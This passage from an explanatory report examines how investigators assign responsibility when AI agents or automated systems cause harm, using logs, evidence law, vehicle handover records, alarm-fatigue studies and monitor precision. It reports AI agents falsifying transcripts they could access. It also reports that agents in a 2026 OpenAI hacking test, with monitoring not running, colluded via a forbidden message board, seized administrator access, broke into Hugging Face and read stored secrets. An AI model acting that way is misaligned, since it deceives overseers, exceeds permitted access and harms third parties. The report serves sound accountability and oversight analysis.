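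This figure covers only agents that were taking a hacking test and had joined an unauthorised message board, and it counts only the falsification that METR detected. It therefore can't be used as a rate for AI transcripts in general. The finding still shows that an agent's transcript can't be treated as a neutral recording of what the agent did, at least where the agent could access the recording.

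Human custody of the records also matters. According to a forum post, *The agents used better integrity primitives*, OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts that METR received by looking for signs of intrusion, and picked a later set with a text search. METR says that its data missed a small fraction of the activity related to the attack. Selecting transcripts by signs of intrusion is a sensible way to find intruders, but it is likely to miss any whose transcripts lack those signs.

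The remedy is to keep a second record that the agent has no permission to write to. In the worked case, the database server can log each deletion it carries out. If the agent's transcript shows a harmless search at 14:07:05 but the server log shows a deletion, the investigator should start from the server log. The agent's stated reasons need even more caution, because no server log can confirm them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation used to justify the action. If the reviewer approved the action based on the agent's summary, the investigator needs both the summary and the underlying command.

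### The presumption that computers work

Courts have sometimes believed computer records far too readily. When Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who managed the branch responsible for the money. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), evidence from Horizon, which turned out not to be working properly, reportedly led to more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute on 24 May 2024.

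Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer's record as evidence in English courts only if the party using it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this rule repealed. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defendant shows that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was.

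A subpostmaster who had not typed an entry in Horizon had almost no way to prove it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The Post Office controlled that access, and it brought many of the prosecutions itself. In 2019 the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon, could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

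The number of convictions was a reason to doubt the Horizon software. Mayer Brown counts 90 in the 11 years before 1999, or about 8 a year, and most of those came after Horizon was introduced in 1996. There were more than 900 over the next 17 years, or over 50 a year. A new accounting system might uncover thefts that the old one missed, so the increase doesn't prove a fault. But even without access to the code, somebody should have asked why so many subpostmasters had apparently become dishonest at once.

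A reviewer accused on the basis of an override log could be in a similar position. Claude Code's log recorded prompt failures as a user clicking "No". That kind of fault would rebut the presumption, but a reviewer would have to know about it to raise it.

Reform has been slow. In a call for evidence that closed in April 2025, the government proposed limiting any change to evidence generated by software, including AI. Evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs, would be left out. An override log contains both kinds. The monitor's risk score is generated, but the reviewer's click, which is the entry most likely to get the reviewer fired, is arguably captured, so the change might not cover it.

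In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption and required courts to give parties a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear". Another peer was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but complained that this left in place the "absurdity" of holding computer evidence to be reliable. The presumption was then still the law, more than a year after the government had opened its review.

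### Duties to keep and hand over logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their life. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Under the 2026 amendments, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

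An investigator would want the log to record the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding gaps in compliance, treats all of these fields as mandatory. But Article 12 of the Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a provider of some other system could argue that a much thinner log complies. The article doesn't require hash chains either.

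Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, generally allows three years from when a victim knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A company could lawfully delete its logs after six months and first hear from a victim a year later.

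The directive gives victims considerable help if the evidence still exists. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can get a court order for relevant evidence that the defendant holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost is proportionate, which could spare some claimants the expense of making sense of raw transcripts.

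If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must presume the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Under the directive's preamble, breaches of safety requirements include a product's lack of legally required logging. Most AI products will have no logging requirement under the AI Act until the Act's logging duties start. When a case is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link even after disclosure, showing that it is likely can be enough for the court to presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

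English courts start by presuming that the computer worked, but the directive can lead a court to the opposite presumption. The directive covers only injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Only individuals can claim under it, so the deployer in the worked case couldn't use it to recover the $50,000. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers. If the victim sues the developer but the deployer holds the override log, the developer has not failed to disclose the log, because it never had it. A defendant that deleted a log before the claim might argue that it also had nothing to disclose, and courts have yet to rule on that argument.

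### What American courts infer from missing evidence

In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues. *To Have and to Hold* (2023), a guide from the IADC, an association of defence lawyers, says the duty applies once someone threatens or starts a lawsuit. Courts call a breach of this duty spoliation. In *Lopez v. Cardenas Markets, LLC* (2023), the US District Court for the District of Nevada defined spoliation to include destroying, significantly altering or failing to preserve evidence when litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable.

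Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic records. It applies if a party had a duty to preserve a record and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the record can't be restored or replaced. Magistrate Judge Grewal wrote in *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC* (2016) that the rules "do not demand perfection". If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order what is needed to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The party must have intended to deprive the other side of the record before the court can presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), as summarised by the law firm Sidley, the judge found that the defendant had been at least negligent. He left the jury to decide whether the failure was intentional and, if so, whether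 to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable.

Suppose a customer in the worked case threatens to sue on day 10, and the deployer forgets to turn off its 30-day deletion. On day 31 the approval log is deleted, and no copy exists. A court could let the customer tell the jury about the loss, but it couldn't tell the jury to assume that the log would have hurt the deployer. If an email turned up from a manager saying "let it expire", the court probably could. The Benavides snapshot fell outside this rule because the plaintiffs recovered it, so Judge Bloom applied the separate rule on disobeying court orders.

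In American law, the harshest inference depends on the company's state of mind, while the EU directive's presumption requires only a failure to disclose. Careless record-keeping is therefore safer for a defendant in America than under the EU directive, unless a jury rejects the defendant's explanation, as happened to Tesla.

### From a trace to evidence that someone can use

A complete, unaltered log can still be of little use to the person who was harmed. Shi and DiFranzo say an investigator should follow an action through seven stages, and the log is only one of them: who permitted the action, the action itself, the trace (the record of what the agent did), the checkpoint before it took effect, an independent check of the result, a way to repair the damage, and a way for those affected to challenge it. Far fewer of the 63 documents they reviewed covered the last three stages than the trace: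 4 clearly described an independent check, 2 a means of recovery, and 1 a way to challenge the action. That last document was about contestable AI in general, not about agents.

Recording how the stages connect is as important as recording each stage. A log can show the deletion without the version of the policy that allowed it, or an approval without what was on the reviewer's screen. A customer whose records vanished may not know that an agent was involved, and so cannot ask for the right entry. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action a single identifier that appears in every version of the record, including the one an affected person can see. In the worked case, that identifier would link the agent's command, the flag, the screen, the approval and the server's deletion entry, and the customer could quote it in a complaint.

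## Establishing who was warned, when, and with what power to act

The records an investigator has secured and tested may still contain thousands of entries, and most have nothing to do with blame. A timeline with one line per warning makes them manageable. Each line covers what the warning displayed, who received it, how long they had to act, what else they were doing, what they could do about it, and what they did. The line for the 61st flag in the worked case is set out vertically below.

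| Point | What the investigator knows | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What was on display | The proposed deletion; it is unclear whether the full command was visible | The screen log, and a replay in that day's version of the software |
| To whom | The reviewer's account | Login records and the staff rota |
| How long they had | The reviewer used 82 seconds, from 14:05:40 to 14:07:02; any time limit is unknown | The approval log and the prompt's settings |
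| What else they were doing | This was the 61st of 100 flags that day | The queue, messages and phone records |
| What they could do | Approve or reject; it is unclear whether they could pause the agent | Permission settings, written instructions and interviews |
| What they did | Approved | The approval log, checked against the server log |

The reviewer spent 82 seconds on a check that takes five minutes to do properly. Whether that was the reviewer's fault depends on how much time was available. If the agent would have waited all afternoon, the reviewer chose to hurry, but if the prompt expired after 90 seconds, nobody could have done the check properly.

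The investigator also needs to separate when something happened from when a person learned of it. Anyone who searches the raw data after an accident will find early signs that nobody noticed at the time. Those signs belong in the timeline, with "nobody" listed as the recipient. Otherwise a reader will assume the company knew about everything listed.

### Four conditions for holding a person answerable

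Janssen's test of whether a human could intervene depends on authority and time, while Gaube and colleagues stress understanding and control. Combining them gives four conditions for holding a person answerable for failing to stop something: enough information to recognise the danger, enough time to respond, the authority to stop it, and a working means of doing so. The same person must meet all four at the same moment. Someone who doesn't may still be to blame for an earlier choice, such as leaving the desk or switching off the alarm.

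An accurate log can still mislead investigators about what a reviewer knew. The entry "Warning displayed, 14:05:40" may be true even if the warning appeared behind another window or consisted of a code the reviewer had never learned. A log can also mislead in the reviewer's favour. If a colleague had mentioned over lunch that the agent was deleting the wrong records, the reviewer knew of the danger even though the software never displayed a warning.

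A person has less time to act than the full interval between the first alert and the harm, because they need part of it to notice the alert, understand it and decide what to do. Ten seconds is enough time to press a brake pedal, but not enough for someone who must read 200 lines of code before acting.

Authority is harder to find in a log because software permissions differ from workplace permissions. The settings may correctly show that the reviewer's account can reject any action, even though a manager has messaged the team never to reject anything from the billing agent without asking her first. Conversely, a junior engineer may have no formal authority over a run but work in an office where junior engineers stop runs every week.

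An entry for a stop request shows that somebody pressed the button, but only the server's log can show whether the agent stopped. In the worked case, the command ran three seconds after the approval, so a reviewer who realised the mistake immediately would have needed a stop button that worked within that time, or a backup to restore the records.

### Driving records and the handover

Lawmakers have designed records to show who was in control of cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, because the question arises so often. Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, requires highly automated cars to store the time and satellite position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. The data is normally kept for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident, and people with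 a claim arising from the accident can obtain it.

The record that Germany's Section 63a requires would settle many disputes in which the driver blames the car and the manufacturer blames the driver. It settles less about fault, because drivers must also take over without being asked when the system obviously can no longer cope. Section 63a requires no entry for that moment, so a driver who ignored thick smoke across the road could have a record with no takeover request.

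UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs when the system switched on and off, when it issued a takeover request, whether it began an emergency manoeuvre, and often the reason for these events. After a takeover request, the car must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to bring itself to a stop. The recorder's timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, which is enough to time a 10-second handover but not a half-second one, although the log still shows the order of events.

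The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 attaches a legal consequence to the handover. Once a person has properly handed the driving to an authorised system, they commit no offence through the way the car drives itself. If the system needs them back, it issues a "transition demand", and their immunity lasts until they take control or the period for doing so runs out. The period must be long enough for a person to prepare and take over, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who fails to. The law thus requires the manufacturer to provide information and time in advance, so that a court doesn't have to start from nothing after a crash. (The government has planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.)

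A driver using Tesla's Autopilot remains responsible for the car throughout. In June 2022 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. In such a case, a log entry of "Autopilot off" at impact would be accurate, but it would suggest that the driver was in control when they had not had time to take over.

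The regulator did not conclude that Tesla had programmed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could blame drivers, although some critics took the finding as evidence of this. A system that switches off when it can't handle a situation would produce the same pattern. The regulator's reporting rule counts any crash in which a driver-assistance system was on during the previous 30 seconds, so a crash still counts if the system switched off shortly before it.

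The same analysis contains evidence against the drivers. Where video existed, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. But nine of those 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute, and four of them gave none at all during the final stretch of Autopilot use. Those drivers could have seen the danger by looking at the road, so the lack of an alert doesn't settle the information condition in their favour, but it does raise the question of whether Tesla's alerts were adequate.

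### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's computer did | Alert to the driver |
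|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed its classification repeatedly, including to "bicycle" and "other" | None |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, then delayed its response for a second, a feature meant to prevent braking for false alarms | None |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car | A sound |

Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The computer had detected something in the road more than five seconds earlier but didn't warn her until it was too late. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own computer was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

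The alert left Vasquez no time to act, so she can't be answerable for failing to respond to it. But her job was to watch the road whether or not the car alerted her. The safety board found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and that she looked up about a second before the crash. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. She had both the authority and the means to brake at any point.

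Accounts differ on what she was looking at. Records showed that a television programme, *The Voice*, was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on a second phone. The streaming record is consistent with either watching or only listening. The difference matters for blame because, if her lawyers are right, part of the distraction came from her employer.

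In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for charging Uber. She also warned that the dashboard video probably did not accurately depict the events, and wanted an expert to work out what a person in the driver's seat would have seen and when. The footage was genuine, but a camera does not record a dark road as the human eye sees it. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The safety board had named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of test drivers as contributing factors.

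### OpenAI and Hugging Face

At a company, the person who receives a warning, the person who understands it and the person who can stop the work may all be different. The best public example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test. Most of the timeline below comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The "message board" in the timeline was an internal software store where the agents, which were meant to work alone, had begun leaving each other notes.

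| Date | Warning | Who learned of it | Who could have stopped the work | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call response staff | Not stated; the on-call staff gave advice | Traced it to the hacking test and advised that the run need not stop |
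| 5 July | An alert after the software store failed | Incident responders and the leaders responsible for them | Responders could take the store offline; who controlled the tests is not stated | Took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | None known to have reached a person, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | Nobody knew there was an intrusion to stop | The test continued |
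| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Security responders | The responders | Began stopping the runs that day |

The May observation came about 46 days before the intrusion, so there was time to act. OpenAI does not say what the team understood, whom it told, or whether it had any authority over the work. The agents' activity in May took place largely in training runs, and a team that could stop a training run might have had no authority over the later hacking test. An investigator would ask for the team's messages from that week before judging any of its members.

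The people on call on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, knew more. They had worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the message board and the software store to move around the network. But agents had gained administrator-level control of the store on the evening of 26 June, and OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of that only on 5 July. The staff may also have thought the test was working as intended, since a test of hacking ability will produce activity that looks like hacking, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

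The published sentence also doesn't identify who received the on-call staff's advice. If the staff could stop the run themselves, "advised" describes a decision they made. If they could only make recommendations, someone else had the authority and may have been told only that there was no need to act. Fault would be distributed very differently in the two cases, and the sentence fits both.

By 5 July the responders had the power to take the store offline, and they used it. They also disabled the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator access and reported the flaw to the store's developer. This was a serious response to the problem as they understood it. But OpenAI says the message board was "not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detection and response, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The people at OpenAI who knew about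 the board were apparently not the ones with the authority to act.

Part of the explanation may be that staff treated the trouble as a security fault rather than a sign of what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood even the later break-in "primarily as a security issue". Staff fixing a security fault would close the hole and restart the service. If they had known that isolated agents had learned to cooperate against the rules, they would have had a reason to keep the test off.

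The decision to resume on 7 July therefore deserves at least as much attention as the advice of 27 June. Whoever approved it could have known about an administrator-level compromise that the on-call staff apparently had not found. OpenAI doesn't name that person or describe the approval. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online.

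The dates also need checking. The technical report says the rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, but the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July. An investigator using only the second document might accuse someone of restarting the tests before the repair. The first date is probably right because it comes with an exact time, but the store's server log should show which date is correct.

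No individual is known to have been warned of the intrusion itself. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The company had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The lack of monitoring is a reason to examine the people who decided what to monitor, since the researchers can't be blamed for ignoring an alert they never received.

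Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's responders received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. The alert concerned unusual account activity, and responders did not know which work to stop until they connected it to the hacking test. OpenAI does not say when they made that connection, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was investigation and how much was hesitation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

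### What executives knew

Some warnings went to people with far more authority than the on-call staff. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a New York Times report based on the messages. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

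*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the two employees saw no extra safeguards afterwards. According to staff cited in the article, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

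These emails belong on the timeline, but they are a different kind of warning from the 27 June alert. Executives learned from them about a weakness in monitoring, though this is not evidence that any executive knew about the message board or the earlier internet access. An executive could be answerable for leaving the weakness in place but not for failing to stop a particular run. The exact dates also matter, because an email sent in June would have left much less time to build better monitoring than one sent in February.

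Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as missing several signs and failing to act on them. That is a fair description of the company, but it would be unfair to apply it to any one employee, because no individual is publicly known to have seen all the signs.

There is little outside evidence on these points. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) gives a similar account, in which problems were detected but not decisively escalated, but it relies on OpenAI's report for the sequence of events. The emails are the main evidence from outside OpenAI's own publications about who knew what.

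OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a shorter account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording comes much closer to admitting that somebody had a duty to act, since "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible.

OpenAI has since begun to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the scanning was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test, provided OpenAI classed the alert among the most severe. The rule also stops harmless work whenever staff can't clear a false alarm in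 time. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its on-call staff were handling that day, or how many of them mattered.

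## Measuring how much a warning deserved to be heeded

A timeline can show that a reviewer saw a warning and had time to act on it. Whether dismissing it was careless also depends on how often warnings of that kind had been right. Hardly anyone would excuse the dismissal if nine in ten had been right. With a rate of only one in a hundred, most people would probably have dismissed the warning too, though they might still have been wrong to.

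### Why most warnings about rare dangers are false

The precision of a warning depends on three quantities. The base rate is the share of actions that are dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous actions that set off a warning. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that set off a warning.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines them. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false alarm rate f. Out of all the actions an agent takes, a share s × b are dangerous and set off a warning, and a share f × (1 − b) are safe and set one off too. Precision is the first share divided by the total of both:

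precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a monitor is right about 95% of dangerous actions and 95% of safe ones, so s is 95% and f is 5%. An agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor flags 95 of the dangerous actions and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. The reviewer gets 5,090 warnings, of which 95 are right, so the precision is 1.9%.

The same monitor looks much better where danger is common:

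| Dangerous actions | Precision of the monitor's warnings |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

An investigator should ask for this monitor's precision rather than its accuracy. The company that sells it could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor that never gave a warning would be 99.9% accurate.

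Catching all 100 dangerous actions instead of 95 would raise the monitor's precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. In the worked case, 1 flag in 100 is a real danger. A monitor that catches 95% of dangerous actions and has a 5% false alarm rate would have the same precision if about 1 action in 1,900 was dangerous, so a precision of 1% doesn't by itself show that somebody built a bad monitor.

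### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have studied this problem for decades, because the monitors beside intensive-care beds raise an alarm whenever a reading looks abnormal. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm recorded in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or about 187 a day for each occupied bed.

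Four nurses with research training then examined all 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of dangerous heart rhythms. They compared each alarm with the full heart trace and, when available, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found 88.8% of the alarms to be false, but precision varied greatly among the six types.

| Alarm | Alarms examined | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 107 | 68% |
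| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 260 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 502 | 13% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 272 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 224 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 40 | 3% |

Fibrillation alarms were right two times in three, but bradycardia alarms were right only 3% of the time. A log that listed both as "critical alarm, no response" would make a nurse who ignored a bradycardia alarm look as careless as one who ignored a fibrillation alarm. The overall figure of 88.8% shouldn't be applied to other hospitals, because a single patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined.

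A true alarm may not require anyone to act. One patient had 334 true tachycardia alarms, but an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 true alarms, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) describes an international standard that calls a medical alarm actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent the patient getting worse. By that measure, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable. An AI monitor can likewise correctly flag a broken rule when the violation is harmless, so an investigator calculating precision must first decide whether to count a flag as correct whenever a rule was broken or only when there was a real danger.

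People respond less to warnings that are frequent and mostly false, which is known as alarm fatigue. Laboratory experiments on vigilance find similar lapses. In hospitals, alarm fatigue can kill patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012 in its warning *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), 80 of which ended in death. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor. In 36 of the incidents someone had inappropriately switched an alarm off, in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25 staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the figures can't show how often they happen or whether they are becoming more common.

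One of those who died was a 60-year-old man who had been hit on the head by a falling branch. His monitor sounded alarms for a racing heart and falling oxygen, but staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. The Joint Commission blames "a system failure" for his death. But the nurses on duty were nearest to the alarm, and a family reading only the log would see an hour of unanswered warnings.

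### Why a high override rate doesn't show fault

Prescribing software gives a closer parallel to an override log, because a doctor has to click past a warning to continue. The warning may be about an allergy, an interaction with another drug, or a dose that is too high. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

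Harm followed few of the overridden alerts (2.3%, 2.5% and 6% in the three papers that tracked it). Van der Sijs argues that only unjustified overriding is a problem. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug for years, or that the allergy record is out of date. Obeying an alert can also do harm if the doctor cancels a drug that the patient needs.

Hospitals have had experts review patients' charts to find out how many overrides were justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, in which the share that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Two of the larger chart reviews show that the override rate has little to do with the share of overrides that were justified.

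The first study covered outpatients between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers examined the charts behind 600 of these overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies.

The second study covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, from July 2016 to April 2017. The staff overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts, a much higher rate than in the first study. But when two pharmacists independently assessed 2,448 of the overrides against criteria fixed in advance, they judged 81.6% appropriate. An investigator who compared only the override rates would have suspected the intensive care staff, even though their overrides were more often appropriate.

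The contrast is sharper between kinds of alert within those six units. Staff overrode 97.1% of the kidney alerts, and the pharmacists judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. Many of these alerts were about routine doses of potassium or magnesium and had little clinical importance. Staff overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but the pharmacists judged only 14.3% of those overrides appropriate, a rough figure because there were only about 21 overrides. If a warning is usually right, few people override it, and those who do are more likely to be making a mistake.

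Overriding could still be unsafe. Other reviewers, who did not know how the pharmacists had classified each override, looked for harm from the drugs. They found 16.5 cases per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference. The evidence of harm is weaker than that ratio suggests, since 52 of the 56 cases could have had some other cause, and the count included abnormal heart readings as well as symptoms. It is also a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome, since the reviewers found no harm from most of the inappropriate overrides but did find some from appropriate ones.

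People whose records look bad can have good reasons for their decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists judged 68.2% of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate. Disciplining these prescribers for their rates alone would have punished them mostly for appropriate overrides.

The override rate may reflect the software more than its users. The Boston hospital had spent years tuning its own prescribing system to remove irrelevant alerts, but lost that tuning when it switched to a commercial product in May 2015. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found far more alerts and a much higher override rate under the new system. The doctors are unlikely to have become careless in the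 same month the hospital changed its software. The study found no harm in the 43 overrides of the most serious interaction alerts that it checked, although the sample is too small to rule harm out.

The newest figures are more extreme. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug in the allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. Many of these alerts could probably have been removed without endangering anybody, although the study infers that patients tolerated a drug because they received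 it, and did not check whether they reacted.

The same data could also mean that prescribers weren't weighing each alert. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones, a smaller gap than one might expect if they had been. Masud and colleagues suggest that some overriding had become automatic. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipated an alert and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common reason in the log was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". A lawyer could present that as proof that the doctor had considered the danger, but the doctor may only have clicked the first option.

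People accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An investigator can't tell whether they are being careless without knowing how many of the accepted actions were harmful.

### Estimating precision from a company's own records

Deployers rarely log whether each past flag was right, and whether anyone can find out later depends partly on what the reviewer decided. If the reviewer approved the flagged action, harm may show up later, but if the reviewer rejected it, the action never happened and nobody learns whether it would have been harmful. Counting a flag as correct only when the action led to a known loss would leave out every danger that reviewers stopped and make the monitor look worse than it was.

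The hospital reviews suggest a better method. The investigator draws a random sample of flags of the same kind from before the incident, leaving out the incident itself, and two experts independently judge them against written criteria. Ideally, the experts don't know which reviewer handled each flag or what happened afterward. In Boston, the two pharmacists agreed on 92.1% of overrides before they discussed the rest, which suggests that the criteria can be applied consistently. If two experts without time pressure can't agree on whether a flag was right, it is hard to blame a reviewer for getting it wrong in a minute.

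Suppose experts examine 1,000 past flags in the worked case and find 10 real dangers. The best estimate of precision is 1%, but the result is consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what a check costs.

### When a warning is worth checking

Low precision makes it understandable that somebody ignored a warning, but it doesn't settle whether they should have. A warning is worth checking when the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the cost of the check:

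check if p × L > C

Here p is the precision of the warning, L is the loss if the danger is real and nobody stops it, and C is the cost of checking.

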